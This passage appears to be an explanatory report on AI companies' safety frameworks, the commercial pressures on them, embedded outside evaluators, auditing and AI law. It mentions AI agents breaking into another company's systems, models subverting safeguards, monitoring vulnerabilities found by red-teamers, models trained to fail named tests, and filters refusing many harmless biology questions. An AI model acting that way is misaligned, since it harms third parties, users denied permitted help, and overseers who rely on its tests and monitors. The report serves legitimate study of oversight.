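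They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice found in any of the 12 frameworks. The ceiling is 54 percent in their detailed results and 51 percent in their summary, because they give two different figures for one of the four parts. The table uses the detailed results.

| Part of the framework | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
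|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Companies scored low on analysing risks partly because the science is still too immature to estimate the risks well. Immature science is a weaker excuse in governance, where the gap between the median and the ceiling is largest, because a company needs no new science to appoint an executive responsible for risk or set up an internal audit. Only Anthropic documented a position similar to a chief risk officer, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. In other industries, such arrangements help to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety.

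Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major actions like pausing development. Some frameworks had become weaker without a clear explanation. If a company doesn't publish its reasons for a change, outsiders can't easily tell whether it corrected a mistake or lowered its standards.

The scores measure documents, so a company with careful staff and a short framework may score worse than one that writes well and ignores its own rules. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is far too high. Stelling and colleagues describe their benchmark as aspirational, and they disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. A different rating by AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas Meta scored slightly higher than DeepMind in this study. The study used version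 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so Anthropic's first place does not reflect the policy changes Anthropic made in February 2026.

### A dropped promise and a clause about rivals

Anthropic had promised to pause training its most powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. It scaled back this promise in version 3.0 of its policy, according to Mint's *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release of its new Astra AI*. Anthropic now argues that if one developer stops while rivals continue without comparable safeguards, the world may be less safe.

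Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the change in a long public list of criticisms of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, defended it as necessary for flexibility, according to thezvi, who reproduces his reply. Amodei describes the company's strategy as a "race to the top", raising the standard for everyone by showing that careful development is possible. He believes this works much better if the company is at the frontier.

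The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how rivals would respond to a pause. Suppose a careful company's next model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a rival's has a 6 percent chance. If both companies go ahead and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 7.9 percent. If the careful company pauses and nothing else changes, the chance falls to 6 percent. The pause would make the world less safe only if it raised the rival's risk above 7.9 percent, perhaps because the rival no longer had to match a careful competitor's standards. That could happen, but a rival with a comfortable lead might also become more careful, as in the model of Armstrong and his co-authors.

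Any company can also use this argument. Each developer can believe that it is the most careful and that its own pause would therefore do the most harm. In the formal model, that belief raises *e*, because a team minds losing more if it expects its rivals to misuse their success. The team then takes fewer precautions, even though its original worry was about safety.

OpenAI's framework has had a clause about rivals since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions:

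1. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than those of the rival.

The clause was one of several parts of the revised framework that drew criticism, Fortune (2025) reported. Its conditions make it much narrower than permission to copy whatever a rival does, and the public announcement would let outsiders object. But the third condition is weaker than it looks, because it would be easiest to meet when the industry's standards had already slipped. If a rival already sold a dangerous ability without safeguards, OpenAI could argue that its own model added little risk.

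Such clauses can also interact. Suppose three companies have safeguards that stop 95, 90 and 50 percent of attacks. If the two stricter companies need only remain more protective than the weakest, both could drop to just above 50 percent. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively.

### Delays that cost money

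Companies have nevertheless accepted some expensive delays. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which press reports had expected in October 2026, and paused some internal training. In November, the company acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow its releases. During the summer pause, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said OpenAI had to bring its training runs up to the new standard. However long this took, she added in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads."

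Anthropic has also delayed models at its own commercial expense. It held back its first model for more safety testing before releasing it in early 2023. According to Amodei's reply to Calvin, the company had models of the Mythos class in February 2026 but offered them only to a limited set of partners for cyberdefence until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards and made them generally available. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause in the same month that it started holding back a particular model, so a company's written policy may not reliably predict its next decision.

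He also cites the strict biological filters, which block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them. Competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. This is a direct example of a safeguard driving away a company's customers. thezvi accepts that Anthropic's choices had serious downsides but thinks other legitimate considerations made several of them necessary.

These delays fit the example of unequal costs better than the idea that companies always put sales first. OpenAI's longest pauses came after its models had broken into another company's systems and the public knew about it. A second break-in would have damaged OpenAI much more than the first, so its share of the expected cost had risen. OpenAI may also have learned that its models were more dangerous than it had thought, which would justify a delay no matter who bore the cost of an accident.

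Customers push for caution when a failure would hurt them. A bank doesn't want an AI agent that ignores its instructions and attacks another company. But customers have less reason to pay for filters that protect strangers from a biological weapon, and they may resent having their own requests refused. Commercial pressure is therefore more likely to make a product reliable than hard to misuse.

Investors can also demand more candour than a safety framework requires. Anthropic disclosed its November determination about AI research in a share-sale prospectus, and companies can be sued for misleading investors in such a document. Stelling and colleagues add that public ratings may influence companies by affecting their reputation with regulators and potential employees. These pressures work best for dangers people can see. An investor who has lost nothing from ten risky releases may reasonably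 conclude from the share price alone that caution was unnecessary.

Some companies want governments to change the incentives. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among developers, together with government measures to "shift incentives" and monitor what each company does. A company in the race described above would have good reason to want this, because a rule that slows everyone would hurt it less than slowing down alone. A large company might also welcome rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

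### What outsiders can tell about motive

This evidence doesn't show why a particular person made a particular decision. A four-day test may reflect impatience, late engineering work or a fear of leaks. A rewritten threshold may be an excuse or an improvement. Graham's statement that he has never felt an actual conflict doesn't rule out commercial influence, because people usually don't notice their own motivated reasoning.

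In their public decisions, companies responded to unclear results by taking the more cautious course for Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Astra. Anthropic took the less cautious course when it interpreted its higher biological threshold for Claude Opus 4.7 and when it placed Mythos 5 below that threshold. For the first three models, caution mainly required filters on a narrow range of biological questions, while for Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 it would have required much more demanding protection against expert teams. One would expect this pattern if cost influenced the decisions, but also if the evidence of danger was stronger for the first three models. Astra doesn't fit the cost explanation, because caution was expensive in that case.

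Six cases are too few to separate these explanations, and they are not a random sample. Companies have more reason to publicise a costly pause than a test they shortened. They may also have abandoned dangerous models without telling anyone.

A larger record could reveal a bias without revealing anyone's motive. If a company had ten results that could equally have gone either way, chance alone would lead it to resolve nine or more in favour of release only about 1 percent of the time. An outsider making this count would need to know every unclear result, when the company received it, and whether the company had already set the launch date. Companies don't routinely publish these details.

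## Outside evaluators, shared standards and law

Outsiders can check how a company resolves its unclear results only if they can see those results. A few companies have let independent researchers test their models since 2023, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some of these researchers desks. Researchers have proposed standards for this work, and legislators have started to require parts of it.

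None of this automatically changes what a mistake costs the company. In the earlier hypothetical, an immediate release cost the developer an expected $500 million and a delay cost it $1 billion. If an outside evaluator confirms the risk, that doesn't by itself change either figure. Her report would change the decision only if it made an immediate release at least $500 million more expensive, for instance by alarming customers, insurers or a regulator. If she can't publish her findings, she mainly helps a company that already wants to do the right thing.

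### From a few days to a desk

The most limited form of access is a connection to the model over the internet. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written reasoning. Such access is enough to measure many abilities, but not to learn how the company uses the model internally or what happened in training.

Evaluators can also review a company's own argument. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4, it read redacted and unredacted drafts and asked Anthropic for further evidence. Both the report and the review went through several revisions. According to METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models, including ones the public could not use.

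Longer visits let evaluators attack a company's defences. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring, and another spent three weeks testing OpenAI's with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR reports that both exercises found new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that outsiders notice things staff miss, but weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a finding that called for cancelling a release, which would cost much more than fixing a monitoring system.

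The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much outside investigators depend on having enough time. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. Had they left after two days, they would have written their report from incomplete data. They also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

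AEF-1, a voluntary standard, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and recommends at least 20 business days for many of them. It includes a list of disclosure questions about the conditions of the evaluation and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. The public learned through such a disclosure that SecureBio had four days with Astra. The standard therefore makes a rushed test more embarrassing for the company, but evaluators can't use it to make the company wait.

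### The terms of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. He thought they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed editorial independence as well. But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

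Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR in the highest and SecureBio in the lowest. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares four of the arrangements.

| Evaluator and host | Team and scope | Access | Publication |
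|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, looking at risks, incidents and company practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Limited to that review | Anthropic must approve |
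| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, looking at whether models try to subvert safeguards | Selected models, training data and records, and approved staff | Two reports, with redactions for confidentiality but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, looking at the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, and approved staff | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

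METR will also look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than the broad survey it proposed in October. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks much like contract work.

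OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", and several researchers objected that the arrangement didn't provide it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the staff messaging service (reproduced in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

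The objection seems right about the promise, because employees are less likely to mention a worry if the company will be told first. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved in the Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. Zvi expects this to make others more cautious, whether or not the dismissals were justified.

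He also points out that the four organisations will study how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, but none has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. So none of them is assigned to ask whether OpenAI read an ambiguous result too generously, or whether a model crossed a capability threshold before the company admitted it. METR's terms at Anthropic do allow it to ask such questions, and it asked one in its report on AI-accelerated research.

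### What a redaction hides

Companies have sound reasons to keep some things secret. An embedded evaluator could carry a training method to a competitor, and a small nonprofit may be easier to steal from than an AI company. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic requires the METR team inside the company to keep its work from METR colleagues, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

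The same fact can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of danger. Suppose that one thorough review in five finds a serious problem, and that the company can remove such a finding without readers noticing three times out of four. Someone who reads a clean report should still think there is a 16 percent chance of a serious problem, compared with 20 percent before she read it. The report gives her little reassurance, even though the evaluators may have done excellent work.

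It helps if the evaluator can tell readers whether important information is missing. In its report on the four companies, METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Such a statement makes a clean report much more valuable. But when the evaluator has to say that something important was redacted, readers can't tell whether it was a serious problem or a harmless trade secret. If 20 percent of reviews find a serious problem and all of those need an important redaction, but so do half of the harmless reviews, then the notice raises the chance of a problem from 20 to 33 percent.

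Apollo's terms have the same limit. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot. They discourage OpenAI from refusing too often, because readers will draw their own conclusions, but the report will still lack the missing evidence.

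Evaluators may also censor themselves. METR and Redwood stood by their Hugging Face findings and were satisfied that OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. However, they acknowledged that worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their drafting, editing and redacting, although no contract required them to take this into account.

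### The evaluators' own interests

Outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access to the models they study. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to models. METR admits that this gives it an incentive to keep relations "cordial". It also works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees, according to METR disclosures reported by NPR.

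Funding from other sources only partly reduces outside evaluators' dependence on AI developers. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep operating if it lost any one company's goodwill. But it couldn't buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused.

Accenture's position is more awkward. The consulting company's AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's products to large companies, so an unwelcome finding could cost Accenture both the evaluation work and some of its other revenue.

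On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence requires. One requirement was that evaluators "should not have other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess. Accenture appears not to meet this requirement. Anthropic accepts that evaluators' funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, and its criteria for evaluators exclude any that depend financially on Anthropic.

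Replacing everyone who has a conflict of interest would leave few people to do the work. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. The companies have also discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but spread the few experts more thinly, and fewer of them could compare different companies' practices.

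### What auditors could borrow

An evaluator tests a model, while an auditor checks whether a company's claims are true and whether it does what it promised. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that cover the whole company, including its security, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. Each audit would carry one of four assurance levels, so that readers know how much the auditor had to take on trust.

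| Level | What the auditor can establish | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Yes, this is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | Yes, as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More than AAL-2, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | No |
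| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

For now, even the leading companies would have audits that can't rule out serious deception. A reader who sees only the word "audited" might assume that the audits had ruled it out.

Much of the proposal comes from older industries. Under strict confidentiality agreements, companies already show secrets to financial auditors, product-testing laboratories and potential buyers. Brundage and colleagues would let a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site. They also want waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

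Financial auditing also shows the risk of an arrangement like Accenture's. In 2000 Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen more for consulting than for auditing its accounts, which turned out to be fraudulent. The United States responded to this and other scandals by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects and disciplines auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

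Anthropic prefers a comparison with banking, where supervisors place examiners inside large banks to notice dangerous risks in time, but concedes the parallel is imperfect. The most important difference is that METR is at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank examiner works for a regulator and the bank can't ask her to leave.

AI auditors also lack the agreed rules that accountants work from. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the full test it promised, counted the results correctly and carried out the response, but not that the threshold was in the right place, because there is no standard to check it against. Audit conclusions also go out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

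### A floor under the competition

Even an honest and well-audited company loses customers if it is careful and its rivals are not. Holding every developer to the same minimum threshold addresses this directly. In the earlier example, each of the two developers gained $1 billion by testing quickly, so a penalty of more than $1 billion would make strict testing the better choice for both if it were always enforced. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the penalty would have to be more than $2 billion.

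A minimum safety standard works badly if it binds only one company. That company would earn $2 billion and its unbound rival $6 billion, and the public would still face the rival's model. A national standard may therefore not be enough if the rival is in another country.

Several bodies could help to set a shared standard. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links government testers from nine countries and the European Union. Its members include the United States and the United Kingdom but not China. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives guidance for outside evaluators. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes recommendations that the company hopes will inform future standards. A developer has valuable experience to contribute, but it will also know which standards its own models already meet and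 could favor those.

It is easier to agree on how to report safety tests than on what counts as dangerous. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for what companies should disclose about their chemical and biological tests, including how they ran them and how the results affected decisions. If every company followed it, readers could compare system cards far more easily. But a company could meet the standard in full while reporting a very high threshold for danger.

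A common threshold can also make a poor measure permanent. For automated research, Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum threshold of five times the earlier pace. If Anthropic had used that threshold instead of its own, which was a doubling, it would probably have had nothing to announce in November 2026. Companies can set stricter limits than the proposed minimum, but a company under commercial pressure has a reason to treat the legal minimum as sufficient.

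Companies also learn what a fixed test contains. They may train a model to fail the named task without removing the underlying ability, or design products to stay just below the threshold. A regulator can keep the tasks secret and replace them often, but this makes it harder for developers to predict what the rule requires.

### What the laws require

Existing laws mostly leave the dangerous level to the companies. The table gives the main rules for developers of the most advanced models.

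| Rule | Who chooses the threshold | Who tests | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The law sets a computing line for which models it covers; companies that follow the code define their own risk levels | The company, with outside evaluators under the code; the EU's AI Office can also test | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |
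| California's SB 53 | The company, in its published framework | The company, which must describe its use of outsiders | A fine of up to $1 million for each violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company, in its published framework | The company | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The company | The company and an independent auditor or evaluator | No legal penalty |

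The European fines are the only ones in the table that could match what a company would gain by testing quickly in the invented race. A company with $40 billion in annual sales could owe $1.2 billion, more than the $1 billion it would gain, if the Commission caught the shortcut and could show that it broke the law. The code of practice asks companies to use qualified independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or nobody suitable is available. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't follow it must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

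California's SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to publish a framework and ignore it, but a company can comply with this rule by publishing a lenient framework and following it. The law gives companies more reason to keep their promises without removing the reason they already had to promise less. It also requires them to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and protects employees who report dangers. These reports may reveal problems that a company's tests missed. New York's law requires reports within 72 hours and creates an office to oversee developers.

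Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028, and California also passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. When NPR reported that no law made outside evaluation mandatory, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued that only such a mandate would change the balance of power between evaluators and companies. A legal requirement stops a company from avoiding a demanding auditor by having no audit. But if the company still chooses and pays the auditor, it can look for a less demanding one.

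Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the one-page White House accord, which includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures. Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how the evaluations should work. It has still had some effect. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors. A vague public promise can push a company to act, but it gives outsiders little basis for arguing that the company should have done more.

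The main legal development since October is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the state wins a large award, developers will expect to bear more of the cost of an accident, an incentive that testing rules mostly do not affect. A court does not have to decide in advance which test a model should pass, but it can act only after something has gone wrong.

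### Rules that fix tests and rules that fix procedures

A legislature that wants to stop dangerous models before an accident has to describe them. Suppose it writes today's hardest cyber test into a bill, and the first audit takes place 18 months later. By then, the length of task that models can complete will have grown about sixfold if it doubles every seven months, or about 23-fold if it doubles every four months. Models have already solved AISI's hardest cyber range on its first use.

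A law that relies on an obsolete test can be too strict or too lax. If it requires safeguards for any model that passes, every new model will soon need them, including some that pose little danger. If it treats failure as evidence of safety, a model with a dangerous ability that the test doesn't measure can go on sale with official approval.

Standards bodies have mostly responded by setting procedures. In its outline for a general standard on testing AI, NIST declined to prescribe particular methods because they change too quickly, and proposed a framework to help organisations choose their own. This gives companies much more freedom than prescribed methods would.

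| | Rule that fixes a test | Rule that fixes a procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Any model that completes this simulated attack needs stronger safeguards | Test every three months, report how hard the evaluators tried, and let an outsider check |
| What a court can check | Whether the model passed | Whether the company followed the steps |
| The company's easiest way round it | Training the model to fail this test | Following every step with easy tests and a high threshold |
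| When abilities change | Someone has to amend the rule | The company can change its tests at once |

A procedure lasts longer because it doesn't depend on what models can do this year. Requirements to test unreleased models, disclose the token budget and give evaluators 20 business days would have made sense in 2023 and probably still will in 2028. They also govern the small choices through which commercial pressure can affect testing. But a company can follow a good procedure, learn that its model is dangerous and release it anyway, unless another rule specifies what it must do in response to the results.

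Legislators can specify the harm and the duty to act in law, and let a specialist body choose the tests. The EU has a limited version of this, because the Commission can change the computing threshold without a new Act. An AI equivalent of the accounting board could replace a saturated test within months. Developers would lobby it, and it would have to recruit from the same few dozen organisations, so it would need independent funding and a legal right of access to the models.

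It would also need a rule for the months when the old test no longer works and the new one isn't ready. If the requirement lapsed during that time, companies would gain from every delay in replacing the test. Requiring a company to keep the safeguards that its last valid test required, and to justify to the body any reduction in them, would give it a reason to help build the next test quickly.
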